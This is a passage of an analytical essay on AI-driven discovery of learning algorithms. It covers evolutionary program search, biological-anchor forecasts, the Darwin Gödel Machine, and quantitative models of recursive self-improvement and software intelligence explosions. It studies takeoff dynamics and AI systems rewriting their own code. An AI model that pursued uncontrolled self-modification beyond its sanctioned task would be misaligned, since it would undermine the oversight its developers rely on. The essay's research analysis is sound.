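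A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before a certain date. If a model trained on text up to 2013 proposed Adam, which appeared in 2014, it could not be recalling the method from its training data. Researchers could also test whether the same model proposes batch normalization and layer normalization, which came soon after. In practice, old web pages contain later edits, and a model limited to old text would probably be weaker because it has less to learn from. Researchers can instead wait for people to publish a new method and check whether a model trained earlier can find it. This works with current models, but each new method is usable only until it enters the training data.

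Another option is to withhold one idea by removing every text and program that uses it from the training data. For an idea as common as momentum, this would leave little of the optimization literature. The ban by Sygkounas and colleagues is a weaker version, because their models had still been trained on the forbidden methods and on the work written in response to them.

Human researchers also recombine existing ideas. Adam joins momentum to an earlier technique that scales steps by past squared gradients, and few people would deny that it was a contribution. By the same standard, a language model's combinations deserve credit when they are new and work well. WOP-CFR and CG-FPD would still be variants, as they would be if people had written them. Crediting combinations also does not show that language models can produce the rarer new components and principles. Whether these searches go beyond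 the model's training data is debated, according to Peran and colleagues, and the learning algorithms found so far do not settle the question.

The performance claims also need outside testing. Lion looked much better in its creators' experiments than in later independent ones. The optimizers from *CliffSearch*, *OPTScientist* and Zimmer's agent have so far been tested only by their own teams, on models with at most 1.1 billion weights.

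### Does evolution add anything to sampling?

If the language model supplies most of the useful knowledge, the evolutionary loop around it may be unnecessary. Researchers can test this by asking the same model for many independent solutions and comparing the best one with the result of the evolutionary search. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, note that researchers usually make this comparison with equal numbers of programs, which gives independent sampling a much smaller token budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, which found none that had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

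Oved and colleagues compared evolutionary search with independent sampling at equal token budgets, with 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, all using GPT-5-mini. Each evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so a proposal uses between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample uses 4,000 to 6,000. A budget of 40 million tokens therefore allows about 1,500 evolutionary proposals at a typical 27,000 tokens each, or 8,000 independent samples at 5,000 each.

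The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best from sampling. Each range covers the three methods:

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Planning data transfers | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

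Evolution clearly helped only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points whose smallest triangle is as large as possible. Editing a good program kept producing better ones on that problem, while a fresh attempt did almost as well on the other tasks. When the comparison ended, evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly stopped improving, so a larger budget would favour evolution somewhat more.

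Oved and colleagues attribute much of evolution's reputation to unequal budgets, but in their own figures most of its apparent advantage over sampling comes from invalid programs that the scorer accepted. Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs lowers the average ratio of evolution's score to sampling's only from 1.09 to 1.07. A small change is expected, since the best of 8,000 random scores is only about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the best of 1,500. Removing the invalid programs lowers the average ratio further, to 1.02. On transaction scheduling, for example, one method at first seemed five times better than sampling because its best program placed only 3 of 300 transactions.

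A simpler loop may be enough where building on earlier programs does help. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) proposes sampling many edits to the best program so far, without islands or an archive, and reports better results than both repeated sampling and evolution. It measures search effort in running time instead of tokens, so its results are not directly comparable with those of Oved and colleagues.

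None of the five tasks involves a learning algorithm, and tokens are the wrong measure of search effort for tasks that do. In *CliffSearch*, the language model cost less than about $10 per run, and training the candidates took most of the resources. Training was also demanding in the study by Sygkounas and colleagues, where each candidate needed 25 training runs. When training takes most of the resources, a fair comparison lets both methods train the same number of candidates, which is the condition that favours evolution slightly more.

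Sygkounas and colleagues have some evidence that the details of their loop matter. When they chose the second parent only by its score, the best fitness was about 0.50, and when they chose it only by how different its code was, the best was about 0.56. Using both gave at least 0.65. But scores that rise from one generation to the next do not prove that evolution is working, because the best score among independent samples also rises as more are drawn. To tell whether evolution adds anything beyond extra sampling, they would need to have GPT-5.2 write the same number of learning algorithms from scratch, under the same ban and with the same training for each.

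## What does the record imply for forecasts of automated AI research?

Every discovered algorithm graded so far is a known method or a variant of one, whether random mutation, a trained network or a language model produced it. A forecaster could read this as a reason for caution about automated research, as the early part of a rising trend, or as a fact about blind search that has little to do with research agents.

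### Will automated research stall at known ideas?

Program searches have mostly rediscovered known ideas. This is a reason to expect automated research to stall at known ideas too, but only if automation itself caused the limit.

Ten machine-made finds, from *AutoML-Zero*'s best program to CG-FPD, fall into the two lower grades of novelty, so none is a new component. Ten finds in a row without one would happen 35% of the time if a tenth of such finds were new components, and 6% of the time if a quarter were. The record makes a rate above a quarter unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish a rate of 5% from zero. Human researchers probably produce new components in far fewer than a tenth of their papers, but this is a guess, since a proper comparison would need a graded sample of human papers.

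The ten results are also among the best known of their kind, not a random sample, so the typical find is probably less original. But unsettled cases received the lower grade, so DiscoRL may contain a new component that its grade doesn't reflect.

Some of the limits on these searches came from restricted search languages, which ruled out batch normalization for *AutoML-Zero* and methods like Muon for the search that found Lion. An agent that writes ordinary code avoids this restriction, but the language models that rewrote regret minimization and reinforcement learning algorithms also wrote ordinary code and still produced variants of existing algorithms. This is the best evidence for the pessimistic inference, although it comes from a handful of searches.

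### Does a widening record point to new algorithms?

The optimistic forecast extrapolates from past searches. Chalmers's search chose eleven coefficients, *AutoML-Zero* assembled whole programs, Lion worked on large models, and DiscoRL's rule trained agents in dozens of games. If each increase in compute or prior knowledge widened what searches found, further increases should lead to new algorithms.

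Forecasts based on this record rely on a weak premise if they assume that novelty grows along with everything else. The discovered algorithms became larger, more general and more useful, but their novelty rose only once, from known methods to variants of them, and *AutoML-Zero* had already reached that level in 2020. People also supplied more as time went on, such as AdamW as the starting point for Lion, so the searches alone do not account for the trend.

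Biological evolution, which Clune also cites, is a better example for the optimists because it produced animals that can learn, and no designer supplied the ideas. One well-known AI forecast based a numerical estimate on it.

### The evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to raise the world's economic growth rate roughly tenfold. The report combines six estimates. One, the evolution anchor, assumes that human-designed search is about as efficient as natural selection. It estimates how much computation all animal brains have done since nervous systems were as primitive as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells.

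The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or on the order of $10^{16}$ seconds. Cotra took nematodes, a group of tiny worms, as typical of our ancestors over that time. She assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any moment and that each brain performed about $10^4$ arithmetic operations per second:

$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^4 = 10^{41} \text{ operations}.$$

The anchor is $10^{18}$ times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a game-playing program that had the largest training run of 2019. If a processor core performs ten billion operations per second, one *AutoML-Zero* run on photographs used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so the anchor equals roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ such runs.

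Cotra was sceptical of this anchor and gave it a weight of 10%. She put another 10% on needing even more computation with the methods of 2020, and the remaining 80% on estimates that require less. She expected engineers to do better than nature because natural populations were far larger than an efficient search needs, and because survival is a noisy test of ability. AlphaStar's training used as much computation as the anchor assigns to a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

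Even $10^{41}$ operations could not have produced a brain by blind guessing. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have ever lived. A blind search with $10^{40}$ guesses can find a program of about 133 bits. The two-layer network that *AutoML-Zero* rediscovered takes about 179 bits in the open search space, and the human genome contains about six billion bits. Evolution must therefore have built on partial successes, as Baum also argued.

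The evolutionary anchor supports the optimistic inference only if programs that learn offer stepping stones as good as those in biology, and if tasks reward each step. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts that a rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing human-level intelligence, but objects that the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

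Simulating the world could easily take more computation than simulating the brains. If the two took equal amounts, each worm's soil, food, predators and body would have to be simulated with 10,000 operations per second. A world that took $10^9$ operations per second for each animal would raise the total to about $10^{46}$. In the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor”*, one reader replied that the training might consist of fairly simple games played for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom likewise think an artificial environment designed to reward intelligence would be more efficient than a copy of nature. The evidence from learned rules is less encouraging, since DiscoRL's rule was worse when it was discovered in simple grid worlds.

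Other estimates of the brains' computation differ widely. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, with $10^{25}$ neurons alive at a time, would take a computer running at $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second, or $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ operations in total. The lower end looks like a mistake, because their least demanding neuron model takes about one operation per second per neuron, which gives a speed of $10^{34}$ and a total of $3 \times 10^{41}$, just above Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*, used a calorie-based method and got an upper limit of $2 \times 10^{40}$, a fifth of Cotra's estimate.

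Shulman and Bostrom conclude that straightforward simulation of biological evolution is out of reach even after a century of improving hardware. Clever engineering could cut the computation required, but they could not say whether by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

### One success out of how many?

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how often evolution fails. If only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs find a record cap set, the cost of finding one is about 35 runs, and someone who saw only a successful run would greatly underestimate it. With evolution, we are in exactly that position. However rarely intelligence evolves, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. If evolution succeeds on a fraction $p$ of planets like ours, the expected cost is

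$$\frac{10^{41}}{p},$$

which is $10^{47}$ if one planet in a million succeeds.

Theorists of observation selection effects disagree about whether our own existence is evidence about $p$. Suppose that on one hypothesis intelligence evolves on every suitable planet, and on another it evolves on one in a million. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a hypothesis becomes more likely in proportion to the number of observers it implies, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would now consider the first a million times as likely as the second. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. Every evolved observer finds that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet under both hypotheses, so the observation favours neither. Shulman and Bostrom note that the Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the evolutionary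 argument, but on almost purely theoretical grounds that some people will find objectionable.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we need evidence that the selection effect could not have produced. Our existence requires that intelligence evolved once, but not that anything like it evolved again in other lineages. Octopuses, crows and elephants all have complex memory and use tools. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, so evolution went from simple nerves to sophisticated learning more than once.

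This is encouraging for program search, but the common ancestor may already have contained the hard part, as AdamW may for a search that starts from it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems of this kind evolved only once, and that some obscure feature of the ancestor could have made later intelligence possible. No other lineage reached the human level, though humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first.

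The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose that intelligence needs $n$ steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Earth took about 4.5 billion years and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so the share of successful planets that would finish as early as ours is

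$$\left(\frac{4.5}{5.6}\right)^n.$$

The probability is about 22% for seven steps, close to the 21% that Shulman and Bostrom cite from Robin Hanson, and about 1% for 20 steps. Our history therefore probably did not contain dozens of lucky steps. But the formula does not depend on how unlikely each step was, so a single step with odds of one in $10^{12}$ would fit the timing just as well as an easier one.

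Evolution shows that a search without foresight can produce new ways of learning. But because we can't count the failures, we don't know how much searching that takes, and we would need to know this to base an optimistic forecast on evolution.

### What happened to the forecast?

Cotra's 2020 forecast for transformative AI centred on the 2050s. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she put the chance at 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She shortened her timeline because of surprisingly fast progress, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and the possibility of training on short tasks.

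By 2026 Cotra's original date looked much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly reduction in the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had expected methods to become about 30% more efficient per year, but later data from Epoch AI suggest that they became three times as efficient each year. Over ten years, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 59,000 instead of 14. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the predicted date moved to 2030.

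The evolution anchor had little to do with this error. Astral Codex Ten gives the anchor as $10^{45}$ operations (Cotra's report has $10^{41}$) and finds that removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the result. The forecast that draws most directly on blind search therefore depends on it very little.

Recent forecasts rely even less on the record of program search and extrapolate instead from what AI systems can do at work. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI system that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. The evidence in that update includes the length of tasks AI systems can complete, how much they speed up programmers,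 and how much revenue they earn.

Cotra now works at METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents. An automatically generated summary of her January 2026 predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence lists a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research and development by the end of the year. A few weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) on the same blog, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

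We cannot infer from AI systems' success at software engineering whether they can invent learning algorithms. Forecasts of automated AI research could be right about automated coding even if program search never finds a new learning principle.

### Agents that read and reason

Many forecasters would dismiss the whole record of blind search because research agents read papers, form hypotheses and choose experiments. On this view, the density of good programs among random ones is little guide to what agents can discover. The argument assumes that these abilities help agents come up with new ideas as well as carry them out.

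An AI agent that understands machine learning has a good prior over programs, which greatly shrinks the search. It still has to test its ideas by training models, usually small ones, and a lucky score misleads it as easily as it misleads an evolutionary search. But the agent can suspect a flaw in the test and design another experiment to check.

There is now plenty of evidence that AI systems can carry out programming work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), they can often complete very large software engineering (SWE) projects if the result is easy to check. In a search for learning algorithms, a program's score is easy to check, but it is harder to check whether the program is new and will work on larger models.

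AI companies report similar progress in their own laboratories. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurement, it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

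Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if it is accurate, it measures who does the work rather than whether the results are new, and an agent can lead a project that produces only a variant of a known method.

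Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested invention more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

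This is the best independent evidence of a gap between execution and invention, but it covers only two questions. Even if agents produced acceptable research half the time, both attempts would be rejected a quarter of the time. The original researchers know their questions better than anyone, but they may prefer their own approach. A larger test would hide who wrote each result and include work by people with the same time and computing budget.

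The result is consistent with the work of Zimmer and colleagues, whose agent improved Muon with a kind of rescaling that other researchers had also found. Reading and reasoning clearly make agents much better at research than blind search, but no one has shown that agents are better at finding new components.

### How much progress needs new principles?

If small improvements compound, automated research could speed up AI considerably without inventing anything fundamentally new. Fifty-six improvements of 2% each would make training about three times as efficient ($1.02^{56} \approx 3$). An organisation with thousands of research agents might find that many in a year.

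The calculation assumes that the improvements multiply, but often they don't. In the Muon experiments, rescaling and weight decay each helped, and combining them kept almost all of both gains because they do different things. But NorMuon, AdaMuon and Muon+ all rescale Muon's updates, so combining them would probably gain little over using the best one.

Small improvements also take many runs to confirm. Suppose a change improves performance by 2%, and performance varies randomly between training runs with a standard deviation of 2%. For the improvement to equal three standard errors, a researcher needs about 18 runs with the change and 18 without it. Agents can do this tedious work well, but they still need the compute for all those runs.

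Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown. They found that EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier from 2019, could match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, with about 44 times less training computation. EfficientNet-B0 came partly from an automated search over architectures built from human-designed parts, so a less open-ended kind of automated search has already contributed to measured progress.

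Astral Codex Ten also argues that the rapid gains since 2020 happened without a paradigm change. The closest candidate was the move around 2024 to models that do more computation before answering, which is too small to count, according to the article. Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised Cotra's method partly because he expected an entirely new approach to make its calculations irrelevant. Progress was faster than Cotra forecast, as Yudkowsky predicted, but it came from the existing approach.

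Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that small improvements are enough. Without the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, the 3,360-fold gain they estimated falls to about 2.6-fold. By this account, two large advances account for almost all of the gain. But the better balance required no new algorithm, only enough experiments to discover that earlier models were the wrong size for their data, and agents already do that kind of research well.

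Some goals, such as machines that learn from as little experience as people do, may still need a new learning principle. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and that AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Closing a 100-fold gap with improvements of 2% would take more than 230 of them, with every gain compounding. But Cotra also thought it plausible that models learned new skills slowly because they were too small, in which case larger versions of known designs could close much of the gap. Until someone knows whether the models' size or their learning algorithm is the obstacle, forecasters can't assume that reaching this goal requires a new algorithm, or that automated research will supply one.

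## Could discovered algorithms speed up their own discovery?

Even modest discoveries would matter far more if each one made the next easier to find. This recursive self-improvement needs a search procedure that gets better at searching because of what it finds. Lion doesn't qualify because the better models it can produce play no part in the search for the next optimizer. AlphaEvolve is a better search procedure than FunSearch, but people made that improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used "recursive self-improvement" to mean an improvement in a system's capacity to improve, not just in its performance on a task.

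Lion does not speed up the search that found it, because each candidate optimizer has to train its own test models. Other discoveries can feed back into the search indirectly. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up code for training Gemini, the language model AlphaEvolve uses, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents and computers can form such a feedback loop together, without any one AI rewriting itself. But improving one component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research.

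### Rewriting by proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) presents a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that making the rewrite now gives a higher expected total reward than leaving the code alone. The program starts with two routines. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other uses a form of Levin's search to try out rewrites and proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, its rewards and whatever its designers know about the environment. Once this routine proves that a rewrite meets the condition, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof routine too.

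If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still find a better rewrite later. Suppose it earns one point per second and has 1,000 seconds left. A rewrite that doubles this rate but deletes the proof routine would earn 2,000 points. If the existing code would find a rewrite that triples the rate after another 100 seconds, waiting earns $100 + 900 \times 3 = 2{,}800$. Because waiting earns more, the machine cannot prove that the first rewrite is better. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and the way it searches for proofs.

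By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof, so the Gödel machine cannot make some useful rewrites even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. But people adopt learning algorithms because they do well in tests, and nobody has proved that AdamW will train next year's language models well. The machine also needs an exact specification, as Hutter's algorithm does, and nobody can write down axioms for photographs or English text.

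### Replacing proof with tests

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Clune, 2025) replaced the proofs with coding tests. The system evolves coding agents, each a Python program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files.

In each of 80 rounds, the search picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The search then tests the new agent on 10 tasks, on 50 more if it passes, and on another 140 if it is among the best. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even with a low score. This was useful because two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their parents.

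The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best. The table shows how they did on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages:

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
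| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The changes also helped with other language models and on the other benchmark, so they were not specific to one test. But some of the apparent gain was probably luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, over seven points more than on the full benchmark.

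The search also started from a deliberately simple agent, and it mostly caught up with existing engineering. Its best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the leading human-designed open-source agent, and worse than the best commercial ones. One run took about two weeks, with two new agents in progress at a time and roughly eight hours spent on each. Zhang and colleagues describe the language model fees as significant.

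The underlying language model never changed, so the system did not discover a better way to learn. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could rewrite the script that trains the model.

A control experiment tested whether self-improvement helped. The first agent wrote all the modifications, so later agents got better at coding but the editor did not. Progress in the control soon tapered off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. This is good evidence that a search can benefit from improving its own editor, at least when the benchmark also measures skill at editing code.

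The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by their descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent that scores 30% but whose offspring reach 50% can rank above one that scores 40% and has poor offspring. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the 2026 system Hyperagents also makes the modification procedure editable and improves in several domains. These systems change the code around a language model without changing how the model learns.

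### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model shows when such a loop speeds up. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of computation can achieve, and $E$ be all the research effort so far. Let $r$ be the number of times $A$ doubles when $E$ doubles, so that $A \propto E^r$. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling $A$ then doubles the research they can do per month.

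Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the previous one, but the work goes twice as fast. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

This is exact under the model's assumptions. If $dE/dt = cE^r$, the time to get from $E$ to $2^{1/r}E$ is proportional to $E^{1-r}$, which changes by this same factor with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

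| $r$ | Factor per doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.35 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 years | 53 years |

For $r = 1.2$, the doubling times add up to 9.2 years, after which efficiency would be infinite. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so eventually $r$ must fall or another assumption must fail. The model also ignores delays and assumes that better training algorithms make running AI researchers more efficient to the same degree.

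Its most doubtful assumption is that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. If effort grows only as $A^s$, the factor becomes $2^{1/r - s}$, and the loop speeds up only if $r \times s$ is greater than 1.

### Can ideas replace experiments?

Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips for experiments does not, many of their ideas will go untested.

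If effort is the square root of the product of thinking and experiments, and experiments are fixed, then $s$ is 0.5. Each doubling then takes 1.26 times as long as the last, even if $r$ is 1.2. If extra thinking is useless without extra experiments, $s$ is 0, and with the same $r$ each doubling takes 1.78 times as long as the last.

One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If training a test model takes half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, which brings $s$ back to 1. But this works only if the experiments stay the same size. If researchers use the gains to build more capable models, and the experiments have to grow with those models, they may not be able to run any more experiments than before. Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody knows how fast the need for experimental compute grows.

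Another reply is that better researchers choose better experiments. If one idea in five works instead of one in ten, finding a good one takes half as many tests. But choosing better ideas doesn't make each test less noisy. Confirming a 2% improvement took 36 training runs in the earlier example, and a better researcher would need about as many unless they found a less noisy measure.

Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips. This loop is slower, and limited electricity, limited capital and local opposition can hold it back. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

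It is still unclear how well research labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of each. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

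More chips would not remove every delay, because there are limits on how much research can run in parallel. Phil Trammell makes this point in a July 2026 Epoch AI report, listed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). Evolutionary program search has the same limit because it has to score each generation before it can build the next, whereas random search could test all its candidates at once with enough machines.

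### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled this feedback loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Forethought, 2025). They assumed that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, held experimental compute constant and let research labour grow in proportion to software quality. A forum version of the paper illustrates a large explosion with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold gain could turn 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed into 30 million far more capable ones working at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and put little faith in its specific numbers.

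Cunningham and colleagues compared a similar model with data in September 2026. They put the return to research, which corresponds to $r$, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and estimated that raising the index by one point takes about 17% more efficiency (a factor of $e^{1/6.5}$). For the loop to keep accelerating on its own, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

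The observed figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening. In the simple model, 9% per point means that $s$ is about 0.6. If $r = 1$ and staff and computing power stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

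This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, which imply different thresholds if research inputs triple each year:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the engineers' fourfold gain were real, the loop would already be strong enough under the highest estimate. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. That is 2% to 4% per point over the same range, which is below every threshold in the table. Research inputs may also be growing faster than before, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

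Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a 2026 research note for METR and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 8%.

A loop can also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick low-hanging fruit. For example, suppose two steps in training each take half of the computation, and agents can improve only one. Cutting that step's computation by a factor of ten makes training 1.8 times as efficient, but no further improvement to it can raise this above 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results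 are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new architectures. Agents are probably less helpful with new learning algorithms too.

### Why did Eurisko stall?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Their exchange appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means such a takeoff. One example they discussed was Eurisko, Lenat's program that revised its own rules of thumb.

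Yudkowsky stressed that Eurisko could change even the rules that changed its other rules, but stalled because each improvement led to too few further ones. He compared this to a compiler, a program that translates code and makes it faster, working on its own code. If it becomes 20% faster, it can use the time saved to find more speedups and become 24% faster, then 24.8%, but never more than 25%. In his view, Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search space.

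Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of everyday facts that people entered by hand. Hanson argued that if knowledge matters more than a program's design, an AI gains less by redesigning itself, and a sudden takeoff is less likely.

Language models lend some support to both Lenat's and Yudkowsky's views. They know far more than Eurisko did, which makes them much better at proposing programs, as Lenat's explanation would predict. But they acquired that knowledge through a general learning method, not by having facts entered by hand, which Yudkowsky had dismissed as a dead end. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was surprised by how little complexity such systems needed, and that AI might gain abilities quickly without the recursive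 self-improvement he had once thought necessary.

Yudkowsky also expected a process that works on itself to either level off or accelerate sharply, according to a summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, and thought steady progress at a human pace very unlikely. The simple model also separates these two outcomes, at $r = 1$, but when $r$ is close to 1 they look alike for a long time. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 8.7 years for $r = 1.05$ and 11.8 years for $r = 0.95$. Eurisko's results don't show whether $r$ is above or below 1 for modern systems. Even Eurisko's own $r$ is unclear, because its progress depended partly on Lenat, who kept pruning its rules.

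### What program search suggests about r

With blind search, $r$ would be close to zero. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes one more instruction, which the search has to guess from 58,000 possibilities. Each doubling then needs 58,000 times as much work as the last, so $r$ is about 0.06. Because the search also runs twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes 29,000 times as long. If a language model narrowed the choice to ten instructions, $r$ would rise to 0.3, but each doubling would still take five times as long as the one before.

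But if every instruction improves the score by itself, each doubling takes about the same amount of work. After five doublings, doubling the total effort would give five more, so $r$ would be 5. The value of $r$ depends almost entirely on whether there are stepping stones to the next algorithm, and the searches so far do not show whether there are.

Rediscovery is a reason to distrust high estimates of $r$ from experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. A search that starts far behind human knowledge can improve quickly by finding what people already know, but may slow down once it catches up. However, $r$ measures efficiency rather than novelty, so a history of finding variants of known algorithms isn't enough to show that $r$ is low.

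The feedback loop may be weaker than small tests suggest. Lion's advantage shrank as models grew, so estimating $r$ from gains on small models would make it too high. Testing at realistic sizes avoids this error but makes experiments a greater bottleneck.

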